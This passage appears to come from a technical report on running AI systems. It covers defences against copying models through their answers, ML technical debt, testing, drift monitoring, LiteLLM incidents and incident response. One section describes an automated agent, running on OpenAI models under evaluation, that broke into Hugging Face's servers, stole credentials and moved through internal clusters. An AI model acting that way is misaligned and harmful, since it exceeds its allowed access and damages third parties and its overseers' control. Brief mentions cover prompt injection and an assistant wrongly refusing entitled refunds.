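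Identity checks make each new account more expensive, but they work poorly when the copier buys access through a reseller, because the provider checks only the reseller. Extending the checks to resellers' customers would close part of this gap. It would also require honest users to give personal documents to more companies, and could exclude people who lack the required documents.

Looking for links between accounts is more promising. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and comparing records across developers, cloud providers and resellers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences covering many requests together could work better than changes to individual answers. But sharing records exposes more information about honest customers, and even an accurate detector will flag many of them. If a provider has 10 million honest accounts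 and 24,000 fraudulent ones, a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 21,600 copiers and 100,000 honest customers.

There is some evidence that current defences slow copying. Constantin relays a Reuters report in which a person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot had then begun distilling Google and Meta models instead. Another source partly blamed the safeguards for a delay to Z.ai's next model. These accounts don't show how much the safeguards achieved, because the sources are anonymous and new US limits on overseas computing could cause further delays. Moonshot's switch suggests, however, that one developer's defences can shift copying to another developer's models.

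### Hiding or altering the reasoning

OpenAI has made its hidden reasoning much harder to extract. O'Shei reports that attacks in the company's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests cover only attacks OpenAI thought to include, so a new technique could succeed more often.

Someone may still be able to copy a model whose exact reasoning is hidden. Many providers show customers a summary of the reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues found that student models trained on approximate traces, reconstructed from summaries and answers, improved about as much after reinforcement learning as those trained on full traces.

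In OpenAI's experiments on programming and defensive security work, by contrast, students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries. The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's students learned from the summaries themselves and had only light reinforcement learning afterwards, while Javaheri and colleagues used reconstructed traces and maths problems. Hiding exact traces probably makes copying harder, by an amount that depends on the skill and on how much further training the copier can do.

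Honest customers also lose access to the model's full reasoning. O'Shei argues that they pay for this reasoning and need it to trace what an agent is doing, because it often contains the first sign that the agent is going wrong. If the travel company's commercial model recommended an unusual refund, staff would have only a summary to help them find out why.

A provider can also alter its answers so that a student model learns poorly from them. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the two lower strengths almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. The highest strength did lasting damage to the student, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. The researchers think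 even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected copiers, which would spare most customers. The evidence suggests that subtle changes may do little against a copier who keeps training. Larger changes might work but would do more harm to customers wrongly suspected of copying. The Next Web objects that these customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. Copiers may notice the changes, since the agencies say the Chinese companies test answers for signs of such countermeasures. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, are working on alterations that take detectability into account, but making changes harder for copiers to spot also hides them from honest customers.

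Watermarks can help a provider detect copying, but they don't prevent it. The provider builds a statistical pattern into its model's word choices and later looks for it in a rival's model. A copier can weaken the pattern by rewording the answers before training on them. Even a match wouldn't prove deliberate copying, because AI-written text is now common on the web and any developer may collect it by accident.

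### Theft, breach of terms or competition

The US government describes these campaigns as theft. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that copying lets foreign companies appear to match US models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5 (CTV News). The administration still supports open-weight models in general (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

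The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the harm spreads beyond the first copier because other Chinese developers can distil from the copy. It says they all save scarce computing power, since the US provider's machines generate the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds that a copy without the original's safety measures makes misuse more likely.

Anthropic's own accusation is narrower in one respect, since it says the exchanges broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. A breach of contract doesn't require anyone to show that a model's answers are property. Fortune (2026) reported uncertainty over where industry-standard practice begins. Developers routinely distil models, and US companies trained theirs on books and web pages whose authors hadn't agreed to it, so it is awkward for them to argue that learning from someone else's output is theft. China's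 embassy rejected the April memo's claims as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Whether copying a model through its answers counts as theft depends on what the copier did. Training on answers bought openly is close to ordinary competition, even if the contract forbids it. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is deceptive, however the answers are used. The case for calling it theft is strongest when someone extracts reasoning that the provider kept secret and never offered for sale.

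The travel company could break its provider's terms on a much smaller scale by saving the commercial model's answers to hard questions and using them to fine-tune its own assistant. Its engineers should first check whether the contract allows this, and record which training examples came from the provider so that they can remove them if it doesn't.

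## How technical debt builds up in machine-learning systems

If the travel company's engineers don't record which training examples came from a provider, they save an hour or two but take on technical debt, because they may later have to discard the whole dataset and retrain the adapter.

The programmer Ward Cunningham proposed the comparison to debt in 1992, writing that "shipping first-time code is like going into debt" (quoted in *Managing Technical Debt*). He thought a little debt was worth taking on if the team soon repaid it by rewriting the code. Until then, the interest would be the extra time the team spent on code that wasn't quite right.

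A shortcut creates work for later, but unlike with a loan, the amount and due date aren't set in advance. Fowler warns in *Technical Debt* that cutting corners to deliver sooner helps for weeks, not months. He also distinguishes debt that a team takes on deliberately from debt it takes on by accident. Machine-learning teams take on a lot of debt by accident because much of it lies in the connections between components, where someone reviewing a single piece of code won't see it.

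### How a change in one part upsets another

Programmers normally divide software into parts so that they can change one without disturbing the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, argues that a trained model weakens those divisions because its behaviour depends on data from elsewhere in the system.

The most basic problem is *entanglement*. A model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how it uses all the others. Suppose the travel company has a model that predicts cancellations from the price, the season and how early the customer booked. Engineers add a weather forecast and retrain the model. It may now rely less on the season, which changes its predictions even for trips too far ahead to have a forecast. Averaging separate models doesn't always prevent this. If one overestimates by 10 and another underestimates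 by 10, their average is exact. Improving the first so that it overestimates by only 4 makes the average 3 too low.

A *correction cascade* starts when a team adjusts a model's output instead of fixing the model. Suppose model A estimates refunds and always comes out €10 too high. The support team needs accurate figures quickly, so it adds a patch that subtracts €10. Months later, another team fixes model A without knowing about the patch. For a booking with a true refund of €200, the possible results are:

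| Situation | Model A's estimate | Estimate the customer sees | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the patch | €210 | €200 | None |
| Fixed model with the patch | €200 | €190 | €10 too low |
| Original model without the patch | €210 | €210 | €10 too high |
| Fixed model without the patch | €200 | €200 | None |

The team that fixed model A sees an improvement in its own tests, which don't include the patch. Even halving A's error would leave customers with estimates €5 too low, so the two teams have to make their changes together. In practice the patch is often another trained model, and other teams may build further corrections on top of it. Sculley and colleagues warn that engineers can then reach a point where improving any one component makes the whole system worse. They suggest giving model A the extra inputs it needs to learn the correction itself, or building a separate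 model.

Outside data can also add to technical debt. An *unstable data dependency* is an input that its producer may change at any time. If a travel company trains a model on a supplier's hotel ratings that have always been too high, the model adapts to the error, and its predictions may get worse when the supplier corrects the ratings. The company could use a frozen copy of the old ratings until it has tested the new ones, but it would then be working with older data and maintaining more versions.

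Inputs that contribute very little are also risky. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on products for which it still relied on them. Regularly testing the model with each input removed would show which inputs the company can safely drop.

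### Hidden users, feedback loops and glue code

An *undeclared consumer* is a person or program that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose a company's AI assistant logs a score for how annoyed each customer seems, and the marketing team starts using those scores to decide who gets a discount. When the engineers retrain the model and the scores rise, the company gives away more discounts and nobody can explain why. Restricting access to the log would force the marketing team to ask the engineers before using it.

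In a *feedback loop*, a model influences the data that later trains it. The travel company fine-tunes on past support conversations, which now include the assistant's own replies. If the assistant tends to offer vouchers instead of refunds, its next version will learn from even more examples of vouchers. The company could limit this by having only staff handle some conversations. Loops between separate systems are harder to find. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page where one system chooses the products and another the reviews. Improving either system changes what visitors click on, which changes the other's data.

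*Glue code* moves data into and out of a ready-made package. The travel company might write thousands of lines to convert its bookings and messages into the format that one serving program accepts, and would have to rewrite them to switch programs. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. They recommend putting packages behind a common interface. A gateway such as LiteLLM provides one for model providers, though the company then depends on the gateway.

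Old experiments add to the code that engineers have to maintain. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly.

*Configuration debt* builds up in settings such as which data to use and how to train. In one example from Sculley and colleagues, a system recorded one input incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, had no data for a second before 7 October, and needed a substitute for a third that wasn't available in the live system. An engineer who forgets any of this can train a faulty model without changing a line of code. Sculley and colleagues want teams to review configuration files as carefully as code, automatically check basic facts about them, and make the differences between two models' settings easy to see.

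"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) draws on its authors' experience at Google. It explains how this debt arises but doesn't measure how common it is or what it costs.

### Counting the shortcuts developers admit

Researchers can search hundreds of projects for comments in which developers acknowledge a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". These comments are called *self-admitted technical debt*. Correction cascades are hard to look for at that scale.

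In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) compared 159 open-source Python projects built around large language models with 159 that used other machine learning and 159 that used none. They ran an automatic detector on the comments in the current code and in the history of changes.

| Measure | Language-model projects | Other machine learning | Other software |
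|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time before a project's first admitted debt | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time an admission stays in the code | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Admissions that developers later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First admissions in a file that developers later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The rates in the top row are close, with a ratio of 1.27 between machine-learning projects and other software. An earlier study by Bhatia and colleagues found twice as much admitted debt in machine-learning projects. The bottom row is more striking because developers remove about half of all admissions but very few of the earliest ones in each file. Selvanayagam and colleagues think this is because later code depends on those early decisions, and they recommend stricter reviews of new files.

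However, when the researchers checked by hand 377 comments that the detector had flagged in language-model projects, they found no admission of debt in 166 (44%). If that error rate holds for all the flagged comments in these projects, developers admit debt in about 2.2% of comments, not 3.95%. The researchers didn't check the other two groups this way, so the ranking of the groups could change too.

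The times are also uncertain, partly because language-model projects are younger and their developers have had less time to clean up. The researchers report a median of 1,144 days before the first admission of debt in a language-model file, which is hard to reconcile with projects that were at most about three years old. Their breakdown by type is also inconsistent. They give debt specific to language models as 22.4% of the classified comments in one place and 15% in another.

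*PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) covers only code that uses language models through services such as OpenAI's or frameworks such as LangChain, which helps developers build prompts and process answers. Its data came from 93,142 Python files that other researchers had collected by January 2024. Removing duplicates, licence notices and other irrelevant text left 340,840 comments, and developers admitted technical debt in 6,042 of them (1.77%). This rate isn't directly comparable with the 3.95% above because the two teams cleaned and searched comments differently.

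Aljohani and Do then classified 998 of the admissions by hand:

- 66 concerned prompts, such as "TODO Figure out how to create system prompt".
- 45 concerned settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.
- 43 concerned frameworks such as LangChain.
- 21 concerned the cost of using a model.
- 6 concerned fine-tuning or the examples given in a prompt.

Together these make up 18% of the sample, so most of the admitted debt was of kinds that aren't specific to language models.

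OpenAI's interface accounts for 54% of the admissions of technical debt, but mainly because so many developers use it. Developers admitted debt in 1.7% of comments in files that used only OpenAI, compared with 2.4% in files that used only LangChain. Aljohani and Do also found the most debt in prompts made up of instructions, but they classified only prompts that came with an admission, so instructions may simply be the most common kind of prompt.

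*A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where developers knowingly use an inefficient algorithm to save time. It cites earlier work that attributed between 5.6% and 20.7% of the technical debt that developers admitted to in deep-learning frameworks to this cause. This debt makes computation slower or more expensive for anyone who builds on such a framework.

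### What admitted debt cannot show

Developers can admit only the shortcuts they notice. In the refund example, the support team might write "temporary fix" beside its patch, but the team that later repairs model A wouldn't, because it doesn't know there is a problem. Undeclared consumers and feedback loops may leave no comment either. A low count of comments admitting debt can therefore mean that a project has little debt or that its developers rarely write comments.

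The counts also weight all debt equally, so a comment about an untidy function counts as much as one about a missing login check. Many comments don't identify the problem. Of the 211 genuine admissions in the sample that Selvanayagam and colleagues checked, 68 were too vague to classify, often containing little more than the word "TODO".

A developer may delete a comment without fixing the shortcut it describes, or fix the code and forget to delete the comment, so a removed comment doesn't always mean the debt was repaid. The studies covered public Python code, so they provide little evidence about private systems like the travel company's, or about debt in its data and contracts.

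### Prompts and models that change

A prompt can contain corrections for one model's tendencies. Suppose the assistant's model offers refunds too readily, and the engineers add an instruction to be very reluctant to offer them. The provider then releases a more cautious model. If the old instruction remains, the assistant may refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them. This is a correction cascade in ordinary language, which is harder to spot than a line of code that subtracts €10. Aljohani and Do note that developers have to keep adjusting carefully designed prompts as providers update their models.

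Recording why each prompt instruction is there and which model it was meant for would help engineers decide what to delete. They should also keep prompts under version control, like code, and retest them before switching models (the next section covers testing).

If the provider withdraws the commercial model, the travel company has to move to another one by the provider's deadline, even if its prompts aren't ready. The company can keep its copy of the open-weight base model for as long as it likes, but it then has to maintain the software that runs the model.

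The outside software that machine-learning systems depend on also changes. Selvanayagam and colleagues found comments in which developers were waiting for someone else's release, such as "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated" (accelerate is a software library). Other comments described substitutes for missing parts, including a substitute for an official Claude 3 tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The developers can't remove such technical debt on their own schedule, and somebody has to remember to check whether the missing release has arrived.

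### Code written by AI

AI tools let developers add code faster than they can understand it. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 sources on the resulting technical debt, including 31 academic papers and 73 sources written for practitioners, such as company blogs and forum posts.

The strongest evidence they describe comes from a study of Cursor, an AI coding tool. The researchers compared GitHub projects, before and after they adopted Cursor, with similar projects that didn't use it. Development sped up, but warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%. Having more code may explain part of the rise. Another study tested seven language models on 28,125 programming prompts and found that all of them sometimes used functions that library maintainers were phasing out. A third found that the coding assistant Copilot,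 when given a "TODO" comment, often copied it into the new code.

The academic and practitioner sources emphasise different problems:

| Concern | Practitioner sources (of 73) | Academic papers (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or duplicated code | 56 | 14 |
| Poor fit with the system's design | 30 | 2 |
| Continuing need for oversight | 19 | 0 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 17 | 0 |
| Adding code too quickly to check it | 13 | 0 |
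| Unclear or unrecorded prompts | 5 | 8 |
| Flaws that come from poor data | 0 | 9 |

Practitioners write mostly about what happens after a model writes code, when a team has to review, explain and maintain it. Researchers pay more attention to the data that shapes what the model writes. The difference may partly reflect what each group can observe, since few researchers can follow a company's team for years. Commercial interests may also contribute. Company blogs make up 38 of the 73 practitioner sources, and some of those companies sell tools for checking code.

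The sources also disagree on whether AI increases debt overall. Several practitioner articles recommend AI tools for reducing it, but the academic evidence is mixed. In one study, specific instructions removed up to 87.1% of the warning signs in Copilot's code, but another found that language models often introduced new problems while fixing old ones. Ehsani and colleagues found no standard benchmark for this kind of debt and no long-term studies of how it accumulates. Their search ended in January 2026, so newer models may write better code than these results suggest. Nobody has yet shown whether the time developers save at the start exceeds the time they later spend on extra maintenance.

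The most common advice, given in 58 of the practitioner sources, is to have a person review the code. Review uses up some of the time saved, and a tired reviewer may approve code they don't understand. The travel company could review changes to refunds, logins and credentials most strictly and allow more freedom in code that only formats internal reports.

### How debt becomes a security problem

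Ordinary technical debt slows a team down a little every day, which gives the team a reason to fix it. A security shortcut may cause no problems for months, until an attacker finds it, so the travel company shouldn't rank its debts only by how much they annoy its engineers.

Workarounds can stop a company from installing security fixes. If the travel company's glue code works only with an old version of its inference server, the company must rewrite that code before it can upgrade. Attacks can begin within hours after a vulnerability is disclosed, as they did with marimo, so a company that needs a week to upgrade may be attacked before it finishes. AI-written code can also make upgrading harder if it depends on functions that the newer version no longer supports.

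Temporary permissions can outlast their purpose. An engineer may turn off PyTorch's restricted loader to open one old pickle file, then forget to turn it back on. The next file PyTorch loads could be malicious. Forgotten keys pose a similar risk, as LiteLLM's unrevoked master key showed. The company could give each security exception an end date and have its release pipeline refuse to build the assistant after that date.

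A model without an owner can stay online long after its developers have moved to other work. Nobody installs fixes for its server or checks who has access, yet colleagues hesitate to switch it off because a system nobody has recorded may depend on its output. Each deployed model needs a named owner and a list of the systems that use its output. When the owner leaves, the company should appoint a successor or retire the model.

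If the travel company hasn't recorded where its training data came from and someone discovers that a dataset has been poisoned, it has to treat every adapter that might have used that dataset as suspect. It may also be unable to rebuild a clean adapter, because its engineers no longer know which examples to leave out.

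## Testing, monitoring and retiring deployed models

To rebuild a clean adapter after a poisoning, the travel company's engineers need to know which data, code and settings produced the old one. They can give every dataset, prompt and model a version that nobody alters once it is in use, and record which versions each release of the assistant uses. One release might combine a commit of the base model with adapter 12, prompt 31 and help-page index 7. If the answers get worse, the engineers can compare this record with the previous release's to see what changed.

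A model alias ending in "latest" points to whichever version the provider currently offers under that name, so the model can change while the alias stays the same. *The Model Migration That Broke Your Prompt Cache Without Warning* (tianpan.co, 2026) therefore recommends requesting a dated version instead.

A company can keep an inventory that lists each model's owner, current version, dependent systems and next review date. A bill of materials lists what a system contains but usually doesn't name the person responsible for the system.

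### Google's ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) presents a checklist of 28 tests based on Google's experience with technical debt, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One test checks whether every input improves the predictions, and another checks whether the model's quality is sufficient for each important group of users.

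A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The team's score is the lowest of its four group totals. Suppose the travel company gets 5 for data, 4 for model development, 6 for infrastructure and 1.5 for monitoring. Its score is 1.5, which the checklist describes as a first pass that may need more investment. Using the average, 4.1, would have put the company in the range for mission-critical systems despite its weak monitoring.

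Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no more than 80% of them used any single test. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that prepared its model's inputs. Few teams checked for *training/serving skew*, where the live system computes an input differently from the training system, although such skew had caused failures at many of the teams. The travel company would have this problem if it trained on prices in euros but the live assistant received them in the customer's currency.

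The scores broadly matched other impressions of the systems' quality, but the paper doesn't report whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures.

### What language models change

The checklist was written mainly for teams that train their own models on labelled examples and update them continuously, but many teams now build on a model that someone else trained. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. It reports that 70% relied on prompting ready-made models rather than adjusting weights, and 74% depended mainly on people to judge the results. Three-quarters of teams used no formal benchmark and instead compared versions on live users or asked experts. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the study ended in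 November 2025, so current practice may differ.

Human judgement is popular partly because a good answer can take many forms, so a test can't simply compare the assistant's explanation of a refund with a stored one. But it can still check whether the assistant found the right booking, gave the right amount and refused to cancel another customer's trip. Engineers should repeat such tests, because the same model can behave differently each time. If the assistant makes a mistake in 10% of attempts, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in a single run, but only about a 12% chance that it won't appear in any of 20 runs (0.9²⁰).

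The code around the model needs tests too. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined this code in 10 popular open-source agents. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output. A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so the researchers also inserted small errors into this code. The tests caught 33.6% of them on average, ranging from under 4% to 71% across agents.

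Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted. Its tests also detected 43 of 250 past bugs from the projects, far more than the two detected by the best existing tool, but still missed more than four-fifths.

Few open-source agent projects test against attackers. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found conventional tests in 87.3% of 157 such projects, but tests that used hostile inputs in only 5.1%. Hostile inputs include prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The study recorded whether tests existed, not whether they worked.

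### Gradual rollout and rollback

Even thorough tests can't reproduce everything customers will do. Breck and colleagues therefore recommend a *canary release*, in which the new version serves a small share of traffic alongside the old one. The share grows if nothing goes wrong.

A canary works best for common faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of conversations, its chance of appearing at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and the new version gets 100 of them. A fault in 1% of conversations has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. A fault in one conversation per thousand would take about a month to reach 95%, and somebody would still have to notice it.

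If the canary fails, the company needs a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version known to work. The engineers should restore the old base model, adapter, prompt and index together, because they tested that combination. Breck and colleagues advise practising rollbacks when there is no emergency. The engineers might then discover that somebody has deleted the old adapter, or that the old version can't read data saved by the new one. A rollback also can't restore bookings the assistant has already cancelled, so the company should limit the assistant's permission to cancel bookings during a canary.

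### Measuring drift

A model can get worse after release without anyone changing it, because customers start asking different questions or the right answers change. Engineers call such changes *drift*. A common measure of drift in a model's inputs is the *population stability index* (PSI). It sorts inputs into groups, or bins, and compares each bin's expected share *e* with its actual share *a*:

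PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the travel company sorts customers' questions into three bins:

| Question about | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bookings | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.102 |
| Changes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Refunds | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.139 |

The total is about 0.24. By the rule of thumb in *Metric Hub* (2026), a value below 0.1 is a very slight change and a value above 0.2 is a significant one.

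The mix of questions can change significantly without making the answers less accurate. If the assistant is right 90% of the time on every type of question, its accuracy stays at 90% whatever the mix. If it is right on 95% of questions about bookings, 90% about changes and 80% about refunds, the new mix lowers its overall accuracy from 90.5% to 87.5%. Accuracy can also fall when the mix stays the same. If the company changes its refund policy and every refund answer becomes wrong, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 74.5% while the PSI remains zero.

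*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) found that an alarm based on input drift both raised false alarms and missed real failures in models that process radio signals. The alarm went off in 43% of time windows under one harmless change, but in only 13% under a condition that severely degraded the model. Across all conditions, it caught 38% of harmful windows and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless ones. A monitor that estimated the model's error directly caught 82% of harmful windows and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. These rates may not carry over to a customer-service assistant, whose errors are harder to estimate.

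Small samples also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised alarms on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 records, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records, and on none with 300 or more. Random variation explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference sample, it alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, which for a batch of 50 is 0.18, just below the threshold.

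Singh recommends another method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for small batches. But the paper says a statistical correction greatly reduces that test's false alarms, while its detailed results show the same number with and without the correction. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that standard tests can detect minuscule changes in very large samples, and relays the argument that what matters is whether a change harms predictions.

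According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), drift measures are weakly linked to actual performance, but teams still use them because the correct answers often arrive late or not at all. The travel company could have staff grade a random sample of conversations each week. With 100 conversations and accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the sample could easily miss the three-point fall in the example. Grading more refund conversations would help, because mistakes there cost the most. The company can also use a high PSI as a signal to grade extra conversations.

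### July 2026: a fault that appeared only on the bill

In July, a LiteLLM fault involving *prompt caching* doubled or tripled some customers' daily spending. Monitoring answers alone would have missed it, because every request appeared to succeed. With prompt caching, a provider can store its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuse it if the next request starts with exactly the same text. According to LiteLLM's incident report, reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing to it costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes of storage.

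Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had started placing system instructions in the middle of conversations. Some older models rejected these requests, so a customer wrote a workaround that moved the instructions to the beginning, and LiteLLM adopted it for everyone. After that, a new instruction changed the start of the text about every three turns, and each time the provider had to reprocess the rest of the conversation. The share of input that came from the cache fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%.

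This was expensive because input read from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal price, while input written to it costs 1.25 times. If 90% of the input comes from the cache and the provider writes the rest to it, the average input price is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25, or about 0.22 times the normal price. At 45%, the average is about 0.73 times the normal price, more than three times what it is at 90%. Total bills rose somewhat less, probably because customers also pay for output, which caching doesn't make cheaper.

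LiteLLM had tested the workaround only with single messages, which can't reveal a problem with reusing earlier turns. The reviewer saw a small patch that passed its tests, and the company's AI review tools didn't flag a problem. LiteLLM released the faulty version on 4 July. A customer noticed the higher costs two days later and reported them on 8 July, and LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July. It now simulates longer sessions every week, and the test fails if spending, cache use, delays or errors are outside their normal range.

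An unusual drop in recorded spending can also indicate a fault. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes how a LiteLLM upgrade in June removed the labels that linked each request to a customer. FutureSearch charged customers nothing for six and a half days, and no alert fired because all of them were set to detect rising costs. An engineer found the fault by accident, after a day in which the company had served 74,636 requests and charged for none. The company now has an alert that fires when labelled spending falls below $5 in an hour.

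### September 2026: a fix that missed the stable release

LiteLLM's *June Stability Update* set a goal of no reported regressions by a release on 29 August. On 24 August, a one-line change introduced a memory fault. When the gateway retried a failed model request, it kept a record of the failed attempt. After the change, each record included copies of the earlier ones, so the total size roughly doubled with every retry, and one kilobyte would grow to a gigabyte after 20 retries.

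LiteLLM merged a fix into its next version, 1.101.0, on 3 September. Two days later it labelled version 1.100.0 stable without the fix, even though someone had reported memory growth in the same code three days before that release. From 7 to 9 September, one customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory, and one process reached 61 gigabytes. This happened only because the customer's model provider also kept failing and the LiteLLM gateway couldn't reach Redis, a program it uses to store shared data.

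A canary might not have exposed this fault, because both failures had to happen at once. A test that deliberately caused both together would have been more useful. Before labelling the version stable, LiteLLM could also have checked whether any fixes merged since the version split off applied to it.

On 9 September the company released a version with only this fix, which made it a fairly safe upgrade. According to LiteLLM's *v1.100.1*, the gateway now keeps separate records for each request and saves only the last four attempts. Going back to version 1.99.1 would also have removed the memory fault, but it would have weakened security. According to LiteLLM's *v1.100.0*, earlier versions ignored some limits on which tools a team or user could call. Engineers should check which security fixes a rollback would undo before making it.

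### Retiring a model

Old models are useful for rollbacks, but each one left running needs security fixes and an owner. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models in service because newer ones broke its workflows. Breck and colleagues suggest serving older models to a small share of users to measure how quality falls with age, and regularly comparing a model with a much simpler one. The results can show that a model needs replacing, or that the company no longer needs it.

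The travel company could set a retirement date, use its logs to find the programs that still call the model, and warn their owners. Switching the model off for an hour may reveal users the logs missed, but it could miss a report that runs once a month. After the final shutdown, the engineers should revoke the model's credentials and remove its server, since an idle server can still be attacked.

The company may want to keep an archived copy of the adapter to investigate later complaints. But an adapter can contain traces of customers' conversations, and Breck and colleagues recommend checking that a customer's request to delete data is also applied to the models trained on it. The company should therefore set a date for deleting the archived copy and keep only the hashes and release records after that.

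### How much process a small team needs

A team of three engineers could spend months automating all 28 of Google's tests and have little time left to improve the assistant. Breck and colleagues accept that different systems can reasonably aim for different scores. They also found that teams usually adopted canary releases because their release tools made it easy. One team without such tools said its only canary release was so painful that it would never do another.

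Keeping a system simple can replace some testing and monitoring. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that teams gave up some capability to keep control. An assistant that can only suggest refunds needs fewer tests than one that issues them. None of these studies measures how many failures a practice prevents or whether the savings cover its cost, so a small team has to choose practices based on what a failure would cost it.

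The travel company can pin versions and practise rollbacks with little work, and both help with almost any fault. A few dozen saved conversations about refunds and cancellations would cover its most expensive mistakes, and alerts for unusually high or low spending would take an afternoon to set up. With 2,000 conversations a day, the company has enough data for daily PSI checks, but these can wait until somebody has time to grade extra conversations when an alarm goes off.

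## Responding to a security incident in an AI system

The travel company's release records and practised rollbacks also help after an attack, but its engineers would have to find out what the intruder read or changed, decide whether they could still trust the model, and tell the people affected.

The US standards agency NIST revised its general guidance on incident response in April 2025. The revised guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), organises the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST considers all six vital to incident response, although the first three come before an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies this guidance to AI systems. CISA has a playbook, refined through two practice exercises,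 on how companies and government can share information about AI incidents.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on the servers that process users' uploaded datasets. A loader accepted code supplied with the dataset, and another part of the system treated text in a configuration file as instructions. Model files can cause the same kinds of problems, as the flaws in Keras showed.

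The code first ran on a machine that only processed datasets. The intruder then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers that work together) over a weekend. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The intruder was an automated agent. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agent had been running on OpenAI models under evaluation.

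Hugging Face closed both entry routes, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. It brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For public models and datasets, it said in its disclosure only that it had found no evidence of tampering, which is a weaker assurance.

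### Records and decisions to prepare

The same model can answer the same prompt differently, so an investigator can't recover a missing answer by asking it again. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends keeping the raw output along with the user's prompt, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and settings such as temperature. Each log entry should also give the time, the caller's identity, the model version (ideally as a commit or hash), any documents the system retrieved and any tools it used. A shared identifier lets investigators match entries from the gateway, the model and connected systems, such as a booking system.

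These logs needn't take up much space. If each of the travel company's 2,000 daily conversations produced 50 kilobytes of records, a year of logs would take up about 37 gigabytes. Privacy is the harder problem, because the logs contain customers' names and travel plans and are worth stealing. The company could encrypt the full logs, delete them after several months, and keep only the records of model versions and tool calls for longer.

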